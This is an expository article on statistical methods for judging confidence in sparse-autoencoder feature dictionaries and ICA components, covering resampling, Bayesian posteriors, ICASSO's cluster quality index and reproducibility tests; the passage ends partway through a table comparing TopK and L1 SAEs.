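# Resampling and Bayesian methods for measuring confidence in learned feature dictionaries

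## Feature dictionaries and the sources of their uncertainty

A feature dictionary is a set of directions in a neural network's activation space, chosen so that a sum of a few of them approximately reproduces the network's internal state at one layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use these dictionaries to break that state into parts a person can understand. They usually learn the dictionary by training a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A single training run produces thousands of directions but doesn't show which of them would reappear in a second run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two SAE training runs on the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that about 30%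 of the features appeared in both.

Statisticians have long measured confidence in estimates like these by repeating the fit and grouping the results, resampling the data, or computing a probability distribution over the possible answers. Choosing among these methods requires knowing what could have come out differently and why.

### Activations as sums of directions

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 activations per token at each layer. A single entry in the vector, or neuron, rarely has one meaning, since it tends to fire in unrelated contexts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each concept as a direction and adds the directions of the concepts present. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition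 to sparse codes*, tested this on an image network. They added its activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activations for a picture of both. The same addition did not work on the raw pixels.

As a formula, the idea is

x ≈ Dz

where x is an activation vector with d entries, D is a matrix whose K columns are the feature directions, and z lists how strongly each feature is active. Nearly all of z is zero. K is usually much larger than d, which makes the dictionary "overcomplete". In the main experiment of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for instance, GPT-2 activations get a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which 64 may be active at once.

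The researcher observes only x. Both D and z are unknown, and without a further restriction, countless pairs of them would fit x. Methods differ in the restriction they impose.

For a fixed D, sparse coding looks for the z with at most k non-zero entries, or active features, that minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − Dz‖. This is computationally intractable for a general D, so practitioners often replace the hard limit with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of z. Signal processing long relied on ready-made dictionaries such as wavelets. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, credit Olshausen and Field with the move to learning D from the data, which they did in 1996 with patches of natural images. Most dictionary-learning algorithms alternate between solving for the codes z with D held fixed and updating D.

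Independent component analysis (ICA) restricts the statistics of the components. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people speaking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, x = As, and the task is to recover both the mixing matrix A (which corresponds to D) and the voices s from the recordings alone. A sum of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so the algorithm can recover a voice by finding the weighted combination of recordings that is least Gaussian. Sparse signals, which are mostly near zero with occasional large values, are strongly non-Gaussian, so ICA and sparse coding can both look for them. However, basic ICA assumes that there are no more components than measurements.

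An SAE keeps the overcomplete dictionary of sparse coding and drops the separate search for each z. A trained encoder computes the code in a single pass, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

W and b are the encoder's weights and offsets, b′ is the decoder's offset, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero and the rest to positive values. S(z) is a sparsity penalty with weight λ. Older SAEs use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, together with an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries and does not necessarily need the penalty. Training or a later rescaling gives the columns of D unit length. Using an encoder instead of searching for each code lets SAEs train on billions of tokens, but Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that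 such a simple encoder may be unable to reproduce the codes that a proper sparse-coding search would find.

Here, a feature is one unit-length column of D together with its activation. Researchers label a feature by looking at the tokens on which it fires most strongly, and give it a description such as "Arabic text". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs work best for discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Such work has no known correct features to compare against, so confidence in a feature has to come from other evidence.

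### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of the features is arbitrary, because reordering the columns of D and the entries of z in the same way leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In ICA, so does doubling a column and halving its component, or flipping the sign of both. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists order, scale and a shift of the origin as ambiguities built into the model. In SAEs, unit-length columns remove the ambiguity of scale. SAE activations also cannot be negative, so two features that point in opposite directions are not interchangeable, and Nelson and colleagues note that trained SAEs often contain such pairs.

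Researchers therefore compare directions and ignore positions in the list. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two unit-length vectors: 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones, −1 for opposite ones. Take two invented runs with three features each, in three dimensions. Run A returns a1 = (1, 0, 0), a2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a3 = (0, 0, 1). Run B returns b1 = (0, 0.6, 0.8), b2 = (0, 0, 1) and b3 = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The similarities are:

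| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| a2 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| a3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

No features match when the two runs are compared position by position (a1 with b1, and so on). Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of run A with the most similar feature of run B, even if another feature of run A is already paired with it. Here a1 and a2 are both matched to b3, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.96, and a3 is matched to b2. With the usual threshold of 0.7, all three features of run A count as found again. One-to-one matching uses each feature at most once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. The highest total is 2.28, with a1 paired to b3, a2 to b1 and a3 to b2. In this pairing a2 has a similarity of only 0.48, so it counts as lost even though b3 is nearly a copy of it.

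On real dictionaries such collisions seem rare. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of common features under either rule, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules picked out nearly the same features, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. The threshold is more of a convention. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a loose standard for "the same direction", although uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never be that close.

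The average similarity under the best one-to-one matching gives a single score for a pair of runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow this score from the ICA literature, where it is called the mean correlation coefficient, and propose it as a routine check on SAEs. They take the absolute value of each similarity, so opposite directions count as equal. This suits ICA better than an SAE with non-negative activations.

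### Four sources of uncertainty

A learned dictionary might have been different if the optimiser had stopped elsewhere, if the training data had been different, or if the analyst had set the problem up another way. The data also may not determine a unique dictionary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, groups variation across seeds, data sets and settings together as estimation error and treats non-identifiability as a separate and deeper problem. For dictionaries, it is useful to separate the sources of estimation error because the available tools capture different parts of it.

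The optimiser is the easiest source of uncertainty to isolate. The SAE loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), and the random initial weights determine which one training ends up near. Paulo and Belrose trained every run on the same data in the same order, so the differences between runs cannot come from the sample.

A dictionary also depends on which text the researcher collected, and rare features are the most sensitive to this. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 500 million tokens and grouped the features by how often they fired. The rarest group fired 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens, or about 50 to 1,200 times in the full sample. Average similarity between runs was 0.51 for this group and 0.96 for the most frequent group. The runs used the same data, so the gap does not directly measure sampling variation, but a direction learned from 50 examples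 would plausibly change if the examples did.

If several dictionaries fit equally well, more data would not help choose between them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. Identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on the method used to fit it. In their example, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a million tosses would give a precise estimate of the ratio but could not determine μ and σ separately.

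ICA has the same problem with Gaussian components. Two independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the data carry no information about the original axes. With at most one Gaussian component, the basic model is identifiable up to order and scale. When there are more sources than measurements, identifiability also depends on the mixing matrix. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) covers this case.

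For sparse dictionaries, the corresponding result depends on the spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2k, no activation vector has two different exact codes with k or fewer active features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) stresses that recovering the true dictionary requires strong structural assumptions even without noise, and that computing the spark is itself intractable. Song and colleagues conclude that TopK SAEs can be consistent in principle. They build on a theorem that if two dictionaries meet the spark condition and perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples, the dictionaries must agree up to order and scale. However, that set has k times the square of "K choose k" examples, a number with more than 360 digits for a dictionary of K = 16,384 features with k = 64 active. Far fewer examples may be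 enough, but real SAEs also reconstruct imperfectly, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

Identifiability fails, for example, when two features only ever fire together, because many other pairs of directions in the same plane will reconstruct the data just as well. Nelson and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption in their guarantees. They also prove that, for some fixed dictionaries, two encoders can reach the same accuracy while activating different features on some inputs. Which inputs activate a feature can therefore remain uncertain even when its direction is perfectly stable.

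Finally, the analyst chooses the dictionary's size, sparsity and architecture. Song and colleagues tested the effect of size on synthetic data with 80 known features. An SAE with 160 columns matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two such SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare columns, several learned directions can represent the same true feature, and which directions are learned varies between runs. When 800 true features had to fit into 80 columns, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and similarity between SAEs fell to 0.60. The right size for real activations is unknown. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves an identifiability result for an unknown number of features, but the result assumes particular conditions on the data and applies only to the minimal set of features.

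Architecture also affects stability, but the evidence conflicts on which architectures are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent. Song and colleagues chose each architecture's settings based on consistency, which may explain part of the difference.

### What a new seed, a bootstrap sample and a posterior reveal

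The simplest check is to rerun the training with a new seed, but what this tests depends on what the seed controls. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, the seed set only the initial weights. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it also determined which data samples were used for training and evaluation. Stability across seeds is therefore evidence of robustness to different data samples only in the second case.

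The bootstrap imitates collecting fresh data. From a data set of n items, one draws n at random with replacement, so some items appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. One then refits the model to each of many such samples and measures how much the estimate varies. The items should be close to independent, which is a reason to resample text by document rather than by token. If each refit also starts from new initial weights, the spread of the estimates combines variation from sampling with variation from the optimiser. Fixing the initial weights reduces the optimiser's contribution but does not remove it, because a slightly different data set can still lead the optimiser to a different solution.

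A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses which answers are plausible before seeing the data, and a model of how likely the data would be under each possible answer. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over answers after seeing the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses and every probability of heads was equally plausible beforehand. The posterior then puts 95% of its probability on a chance of heads between 0.39 and 0.89. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval is 0.67 to 0.73. For the simulated coin above, the posterior for the ratio μ/σ also narrows with more data, but μ and σ remain spread over all the values consistent with the prior and the ratio. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends Bayesian methods for interpretability partly because the posterior stays wide where the data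 cannot determine the answer.

| Source of uncertainty | New seed, same data | Bootstrap sample | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser stops in a different solution | Yes | Yes, if each refit starts from new weights | Not part of an exact posterior; can distort an approximate one |
| Finite data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several dictionaries fit equally well | Only if the runs happen to land on different ones | Only if the refits happen to land on different ones | Yes, if the computation reaches all of them |
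| Analyst's choices | No | No | Only choices that the prior leaves open |

Disagreement between seeds may mean that the optimiser got stuck in poor solutions, or that there are many equally good ones. Agreement is also ambiguous, because an optimiser biased towards certain solutions can return the same member of a large family of solutions every time. None of the three tools captures the effect of the analyst's choices unless someone deliberately varies those choices. The tools also don't capture the possibility that the linear model x ≈ Dz is wrong for the network, because a badly chosen model can give very repeatable results.

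### Requirements for a confidence measure

A number meant to express confidence in a learned feature should meet four requirements. The first is that it must apply to that single feature. The TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained scored about 0.80 on average, but the group averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.96, so a researcher can infer little about one feature from the overall average.

Researchers should also state whether the number covers variation in initial weights, data, both, or a range of dictionary sizes. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a feature would still be learned from a different corpus or only from different initial weights.

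A confidence measure needs to be tested on cases where the answer is known, such as synthetic data with a planted dictionary or a null case, in which there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study that scanned a dead salmon and, using the then-standard analysis, found regions responding to human emotions. The paper cites work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random, untrained weights. If an untrained network's features scored as high on a confidence measure as a trained network's, the measure would be detecting something other than what the trained network had learned.

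The last requirement is that measuring uncertainty takes a manageable amount of compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that good statistical practice need not take much, since resampling can reuse stored activations and 20 random controls are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. That holds for methods that are quick to rerun, but a dictionary needs a new training run for every seed and every bootstrap sample. Paulo and Belrose trained each of their small-model SAEs on 8 billion tokens. At that scale, a hundred bootstrap refits would process 800 billion tokens to put error bars on one dictionary, for one layer of a model with 160 million parameters.

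## ICASSO: clustering repeated runs of independent component analysis on brain recordings

Rerunning ICA on a brain recording takes far less compute than retraining an SAE, so neuroscientists could repeat their analyses long before anyone compared SAEs across seeds. *ICASSO* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) made this repetition a standard procedure. The software package runs ICA many times, groups similar components into clusters and scores each cluster by how compact and isolated it is.

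Like the microphones in the room with two speakers, each sensor around the head picks up a mixture of signals. These come from different parts of the brain and from eye movements, heartbeats and muscles, and ICA can often separate them. It returns as many components as the user asks for but doesn't show which are reliable, and most ICA algorithms give different components when run again. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives the same components each time because its solution is unique.

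Himberg and Hyvärinen distinguish algorithmic reliability from statistical reliability. Algorithmic reliability is in doubt because most ICA algorithms, like SAE training, stop at a local optimum of the function they optimise, called the contrast function in ICA. Statistical reliability would be in doubt even if the algorithm always found the best solution, because a finite recording gives estimates with sampling error. Real data also never follow the ICA model exactly, so the contrast function may have many equally good optima, in which case the components are "simply not well-defined".

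ICASSO tests algorithmic reliability by rerunning ICA from different initial values, and statistical reliability by rerunning it on bootstrapped data. These tests don't fully separate the two kinds of reliability, because different initial values can also lead to equally good optima, which Himberg and Hyvärinen count as a statistical problem.

### From repeated runs to clusters

The user first chooses the number of runs, M, and the settings for FastICA, the ICA algorithm that ICASSO calls. The runs can use the same data with new random initial values, use bootstrapped data with the same initial values, or vary both. Each run returns a demixing matrix, and each row of the matrix converts the recorded signals into one component. ICASSO pools the estimates from all runs, so 15 runs with 20 components each give 300 estimates.

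It then computes the similarity of every pair of estimates i and j as the absolute value of their correlation:

σ_ij = |r_ij|, with r_ij = w_i Σ w_jᵀ

Here w_i and w_j are two rows of the demixing matrices, scaled so that each component has unit variance, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the original recording. The absolute value removes the arbitrary sign. The formula applies every estimate to the same recording, so components from different bootstrap samples can be compared. It measures whether two components are active at the same times, whereas the usual comparison of SAEs uses only the feature directions.

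ICASSO clusters the estimates by first converting their similarities into distances, 1 − σ_ij, and putting each estimate in its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, a rule called average linkage, until one cluster remains. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at some level gives L clusters. Single linkage, which uses the distance between the two closest members, tends to be more sensitive to noise. Complete linkage uses the distance between the two farthest members, and in Himberg and Hyvärinen's tests it joined clusters inconsistently when L was smaller than the dimension of the data.

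By default, the number of clusters, L, equals the number of dimensions. If 15 runs all found the same 20 components, the result would be 20 clusters of 15 estimates, one from each run. The algorithm doesn't enforce this, so a cluster may contain two estimates from one run and none from another.

ICASSO represents each cluster by its centrotype, the member with the highest total similarity to the other members. Unlike an average, the centrotype is a component that some run returned. Himberg and Hyvärinen consider it more reliable than the corresponding component from any single run. They also point out that choosing the run with the best overall fit would not show which of its components are reliable. Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* notes that, because the centrotypes come from different runs, they are usually not strictly orthogonal after whitening (rescaling the data so that all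 directions have equal variance and no correlation). Users who need orthogonal components must restore this property themselves.

Finally, the package draws all the estimates as points on a two-dimensional map, with an outline around each cluster and lines between similar estimates, so that the user can see which clusters are compact and which overlap.

ICASSO compares every pair of estimates, which limits how many it can handle. The documentation gives a practical maximum of about 1,000 to 2,000 estimates in total, with 50 runs of 15 components as a suitable example. A single dictionary with 16,384 features would exceed that limit, so using ICASSO on language models means extracting fewer components or replacing the clustering step.

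### The cluster quality index

For a cluster C with m of the T estimates, the cluster quality index is

Iq(C) = (1/m²) Σ σ_ij [i and j in C] − (1/(m(T − m))) Σ σ_ij [i in C, j outside C]

The first term is the average similarity inside the cluster, and the second is the average similarity between its members and all other estimates. A cluster scores 1 if its members are identical to each other and uncorrelated with all other estimates. The score falls when the members differ from each other or resemble estimates outside the cluster.

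Suppose a cluster has three estimates, with a similarity of 0.96 between any two of them and an average similarity of 0.05 to the estimates outside. The first sum runs over nine pairs because it includes each estimate paired with itself. The three self-pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other six have 0.96, so the sum is 8.76 and the average is 0.973. Subtracting 0.05 gives an Iq of 0.92. A looser cluster of three, with a similarity of 0.5 inside and 0.2 outside, has an internal average of (3 + 6 × 0.5)/9 = 0.667 and an Iq of 0.47.

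Without the self-pairs, the scores would be 0.91 and 0.30. In general, they add (1 − s)/m to the score, where s is the average similarity between different members. This hardly affects tight clusters but flatters loose ones, especially when M is small and the clusters therefore have few members:

| Estimates in the cluster | Iq with 0.96 inside, 0.05 outside | Iq with 0.50 inside, 0.20 outside |
|---|---|---|
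| 3 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Any number, self-pairs left out | 0.91 | 0.30 |

A cluster with one member has an internal similarity of 1. If its average similarity to the other estimates is 0.2, its Iq is 0.80, even though only one run found the component. A researcher who reports Iq should therefore also report how many runs contributed to each cluster.

### The 2003 experiment

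Himberg and Hyvärinen tested ICASSO on a magnetoencephalography (MEG) recording. MEG measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. The recording had 122 channels, lasted about two minutes and contained 17,730 samples, with interference from heartbeats, eye movements, muscles and a digital watch. Himberg and Hyvärinen used PCA to reduce the channels to 20 dimensions, which removes noise and makes overfitting less likely.

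They ran the package repeatedly with M = 15 in three settings. Setting I used new initial values for every run, with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, as the contrast function. Setting II replaced kurtosis with a contrast function based on the hyperbolic tangent. Setting III used kurtosis again but also bootstrapped the data.

The detailed results come from one test in setting I, with the 300 estimates in 20 clusters. Iq dropped noticeably after the top 11 clusters, which had these sources:

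| Cluster | Source of the signal |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Eye movements |
| 3 | Heartbeat |
| 4 | Unknown |
| 5 and 6 | Muscle activity from biting |
| 7 | Digital watch |
| 8 to 11 | Unknown |

Himberg and Hyvärinen knew the identified sources from earlier studies of the same data, so the high ranks of these strong signals are some evidence that Iq picks out real sources. The top four clusters remained the top four whenever they repeated the experiment, although the first two occasionally swapped places. The biting components were less stable, particularly in setting II, so changing the contrast function can alter which components look reliable.

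The component in cluster 4 appeared reliably in repeated experiments and in the other settings, but nobody could explain it physiologically. It could be unfamiliar brain activity or another unrecognised source of interference. Its stability doesn't help to decide between them, since the watch component was also highly repeatable and had nothing to do with the brain.

Setting I used the same data in every run, so its ranking reflects only sensitivity to the initial values. Setting III adds sampling variation but may understate it. The recording has about 150 samples per second, and the researchers had filtered out frequencies above 45 Hz, so neighbouring samples are strongly correlated. A bootstrap that draws them individually treats them as independent, which makes the recording look more informative than it is. The experiment also can't confirm that centrotypes are better estimates than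 a single run's components, because the true signals are unknown.

The number of clusters was hard to determine. Himberg and Hyvärinen considered five indices for estimating the natural number of clusters in a data set. In the test run, the R-index gave 9 clusters, with a second local optimum at 13. Two other indices gave 12 and 21, which is more than the number of dimensions. The remaining two gave 2 clusters in every experiment, so they were useless for this purpose.

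Some of this disagreement is harmless. Reducing the number of clusters from 20 to 13 merged only clusters outside the top 11, and the Iq of an unmerged cluster doesn't change, because the estimates inside and outside it stay the same. But reducing it to 9 would have required merging some of the top 11. Himberg and Hyvärinen left the choice to the user, who can inspect several levels of the tree.

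Later software uses Iq to choose the number of components. stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm* describes a Python version of the method that repeats the procedure for a range of component counts and plots the Iq values for each. Extracting too few components can fuse separate signals, while too many can split one signal into noisy parts. Users look for a number large enough to capture the information in the data but small enough to avoid many unstable components. According to the documentation, the plots may not show a clear turning point.

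### What a high Iq leaves open

*Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time series via clustering and visualization* (Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito, 2004) presented the approach to brain-imaging researchers, many of whom now report Iq as a routine check. For example, *Detection and characterization of resting state functional networks in squirrel monkey brain* (2023) reports an Iq above 0.97 for all 15 components and interprets this as high reliability. These scores show that repeated ICA runs gave nearly the same components, but what they imply about the chance of finding those components in other animals is less clear.

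Iq has no known null distribution, which is the range of scores to expect from data in which there is nothing to find. Even random estimates would form clusters with scores above zero, because two random directions in 20 dimensions have an average absolute correlation of about 0.18 and the clustering algorithm groups the most similar estimates. These scores would depend on the number of dimensions, runs and clusters, so an Iq of 0.6 could mean different things in two studies.

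Iq measures how tight a cluster is and doesn't account for how many runs contributed to it, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a component has a 90% chance of being real or of appearing in the next run. The score also has no known distribution under chance, so nobody knows what share of the components above a cutoff such as 0.8 would be false.

A component's high Iq in one data set doesn't guarantee a close match in another. *Functional Network Overlap as Revealed by fMRI Using sICA* (2015) applied ICASSO to four sets of brain scans. Most components in each set had an Iq above 0.8, and between one and six per set scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers then matched 42 components from one data set with their counterparts in the other three and calculated the six pairwise correlations within each group of four. Of the 252 correlations, 88% were at least 0.5, but 13 of the 42 components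 had at least one correlation below that level. Some of the differences may be genuine, because the data sets came from different experiments.

### Correcting for chance

Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011), in *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection*, addressed the missing null distribution. They worked with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across tens of thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. In ICA of fMRI data, each component is usually a spatial map of voxels that vary together.

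Pendse and colleagues objected that ICASSO makes the user choose the number of clusters and lets one run contribute several estimates to the same cluster. They built on an alternative, RAICAR, which aligns components across runs and ranks them by reproducibility. RAICAR's users had picked a cutoff by eye or by an arbitrary rule. The extension instead simulates the reproducibility scores expected if the runs had nothing in common, and uses them to convert each component's actual score into a p-value. Pendse and colleagues also found that scores were much lower when the runs came from different people than when all runs used one person's data, so a fixed cutoff would be too lenient in one case or too strict in the other.

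Kemmer, Bowman and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the strength of structural connectivity underlying functional brain networks*, instead built a correction for chance into the score. Their bootstrap draws whole people with replacement, so it captures differences between individuals. They extract q components from the full data set and from each bootstrap sample. For each original component, they find the bootstrap component whose spatial map correlates with it most strongly. The reliability index is then

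R = (a − c)/(1 − c)

where a is the average absolute correlation with these best matches and c is the average absolute correlation with all the bootstrap components. If a is 0.90 and c is 0.15, R is 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. Perfect reproduction gives 1.

The correction is incomplete because a is an average of the largest of q correlations, while c is an average over all of them. Suppose a component has no real counterpart and its correlations with 15 bootstrap components are random values around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their average absolute value would be about 0.08, but the largest would typically be about 0.2, so R would be about 0.13 instead of 0. Comparing a with the largest correlation expected by chance would remove this bias.

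Kemmer and colleagues checked the reliability index R against a separate measurement, using another type of scan to estimate how strongly nerve fibres connect the regions in each component. Components with stronger connections tended to have a higher R, which suggests that R reflects something about the brain beyond the behaviour of the algorithm. The evidence is limited, however, because they extracted only 15 components from the scans of 20 people.

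### Splitting the subjects into groups

A more demanding check is to fit separate models to separate groups of people. Varoquaux, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2009) did this in *CanICA*, using fMRI scans of 12 volunteers at rest. CanICA is a form of ICA for groups. It first identifies the subspace that the subjects share, using canonical correlation analysis (which finds patterns shared across data sets), and then runs ICA within that subspace. To test reproducibility, Varoquaux and colleagues divided the volunteers into two groups of six, fitted CanICA to each group and compared the results. They did this for 38 different splits.

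Two scores summarise the matrix of correlations between the components of the two groups. The score e is the sum of all the squared correlations divided by the number of components, and measures whether the two sets of components span the same subspace. The score t is the average absolute correlation after matching the components one to one, and measures whether the individual components agree.

The values of e and t can differ sharply. Suppose one group gives two perpendicular components and the other gives the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. All four correlations have an absolute value of 0.71, or 0.5 when squared. Then e is (4 × 0.5)/2 = 1, because both pairs span the same plane, but t is 0.71. A high e with a lower t means the data determine the subspace better than the components within it.

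*A group model for stable multi-subject ICA on fMRI datasets* (Varoquaux, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2010) reported an e of 0.71 and a t of 0.72 for a refined version of CanICA on resting-state scans. Without the canonical correlation step, both scores fell to 0.36. This suggests that much of the instability came from the choice of subspace before ICA. Changing the FastICA settings changed t by only about 0.01.

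In the resting-state data, 91% of individual components had a match in the other group with a correlation above 0.5, but only 55% had one above 0.75. In a second data set, in which subjects performed simple tasks during much shorter scans, the shares were 64% and 19%. Varoquaux and colleagues also gave each component extracted from all the subjects its own reproducibility score, which is the average of its best correlations across the smaller groups.

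Because each group contains only half the subjects, such scores probably underestimate how reproducible the components from the full data set are. With the task data, t rose from 0.55 for 12 subjects to 0.72 for 62. The average can also err in the other direction by hiding local changes. In the 2009 paper, Varoquaux and colleagues compared two groups of 11 people that shared all but one member. An active region in the left parietal lobe was clearly visible in a component from one group but didn't stand out from noise in the corresponding component from the other.

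CanICA tests the significance of the shared subspace, but not of the individual components that ICA then finds within it. It keeps a shared pattern only if noise alone would produce such a strong canonical correlation less than 5% of the time. Movement and fluctuations in cerebrospinal fluid also produced patterns that recurred across subjects. In the 2010 analysis, the researchers judged by eye that only 26 of the 42 resting-state components were likely brain networks.

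### A test with a known error rate

In a 2011 *NeuroImage* paper, *Testing the ICA mixing matrix based on inter-subject or inter-session consistency*, Hyvärinen proposed a formal test that runs ICA separately on each person's data and counts a component as significant if a sufficiently similar one appears in at least one other person. The test also works for several recordings of one person. The null hypothesis is that different people's components have nothing in common, either because ICA failed completely or because their brains produced unrelated patterns. Hyvärinen models this as a random rotation of each person's estimated mixing matrix.

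This model has the advantage of a known chance distribution. With n components per person, the square of the similarity between two randomly rotated components follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2. For n = 20, a single pair has a probability of about 0.0004 of reaching a similarity of 0.7 or more. Two people with 20 components each have 400 pairs, so the expected number of chance matches at that threshold is about 0.16. A single match at 0.7 would therefore not be significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons.

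The 2011 test compares columns of the mixing matrix, which in MEG show how strongly each component reaches each sensor. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) extends the test to the components themselves, such as the spatial maps from fMRI. Neighbouring voxels have similar values, so unrelated maps resemble each other more than independent random numbers would. To allow for this, the extended test replaces n with an effective dimension, equal to 1 divided by the average squared similarity between the maps of different people. When the maps are more alike in general, this dimension is lower and a match requires a higher similarity.

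Significant matches then form clusters, with at most one component from each person. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar limit the probability of creating even one false cluster, which they regard as the more serious error, and separately limit the share of wrong members added to clusters. They count members instead of links because counting links would understate the error. For example, a correct cluster of 10 components has 45 links. If one false link adds a wrong component, the error rate is 1 in 46 by links but 1 in 11 by members.

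They checked these error rates on simulated data for 12 subjects with 40 components each, where they knew which components the subjects shared. Both rates had a target of 10%. Over 250 trials per condition, the share of wrong members always stayed below the target. The probability of a false cluster reached about 10% in many conditions and rose to 15% when the noise had heavier tails than the test assumes. ICASSO's original evaluation had no comparable check because it used only recordings from a real brain, where the true components were unknown.

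On real resting-state scans from 10 people, with 48 components each, the test found 36 clusters at the 5% level, containing 31% of all the components. Tightening the level to 1% reduced the number of clusters only to 34. Changing the number of components per person had a much larger effect: 25 components gave 18 clusters, and 75 gave 93. The p-values hold for a given analysis and don't cover the uncertainty about how many components to extract.

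The test can't be applied to ICASSO's output. Hyvärinen warns on his software page that the two packages are incompatible, probably because the test assumes orthogonal components and ICASSO's centrotypes needn't be orthogonal. The test also doesn't distinguish artefacts from brain activity, so a recurring artefact can be highly significant.

A component that fails the test may still be real, because a pattern specific to one person has no counterpart in other people. Groppe (2009) makes a related argument for electrical recordings from the scalp, where anatomical differences change how the same source appears at the sensors, and concludes that the reliability of components is worth testing within each person, whether or not people are later compared.

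## Counting how often a feature reappears in 96 sparse autoencoders

Neuroscientists could judge an ICA component by dozens of repeated runs. Research on SAEs began by comparing just two runs that differed only in their seed. This shows how much of a dictionary is repeatable, but reveals little about any single feature. In June 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same data and counted how often each feature reappeared.

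### Two runs at a time

Paulo and Belrose's figure of about 30% is for dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, and it uses a strict definition of a shared feature. They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions (the columns of D) and once on the encoder directions (the rows of W). A feature counts as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same counterpart and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. By this definition, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, shared 42% of their features. The overlap fell when they enlarged the dictionary or allowed more features to be active at once, and it rose with longer training.

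Song and colleagues measured average similarity instead. Their TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia 160M (three runs) and 0.79 on the larger Gemma 2 2B (two runs). These averages are compatible with a much lower share of common features. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% of the pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. They automatically generated a description of each feature and asked a language model to rate how similar the two descriptions in each pair were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. The top group contains 83% of all pairs, so the ratings don't show whether 0.7 is a good threshold.

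### Whether TopK makes features less stable

Four groups have compared TopK SAEs with ReLU SAEs trained on an L1 penalty, and three of them found L1 more stable. Paulo and Belrose saw more overlap with L1 even at similar sparsity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* also reports that TopK was the least consistent method it tested. The results of the other two groups point in opposite directions:

| Study | Model | Measure | TopK | ReLU with L1 |
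|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | Average similarity of matched pairs | 0.82 | 0.47 |
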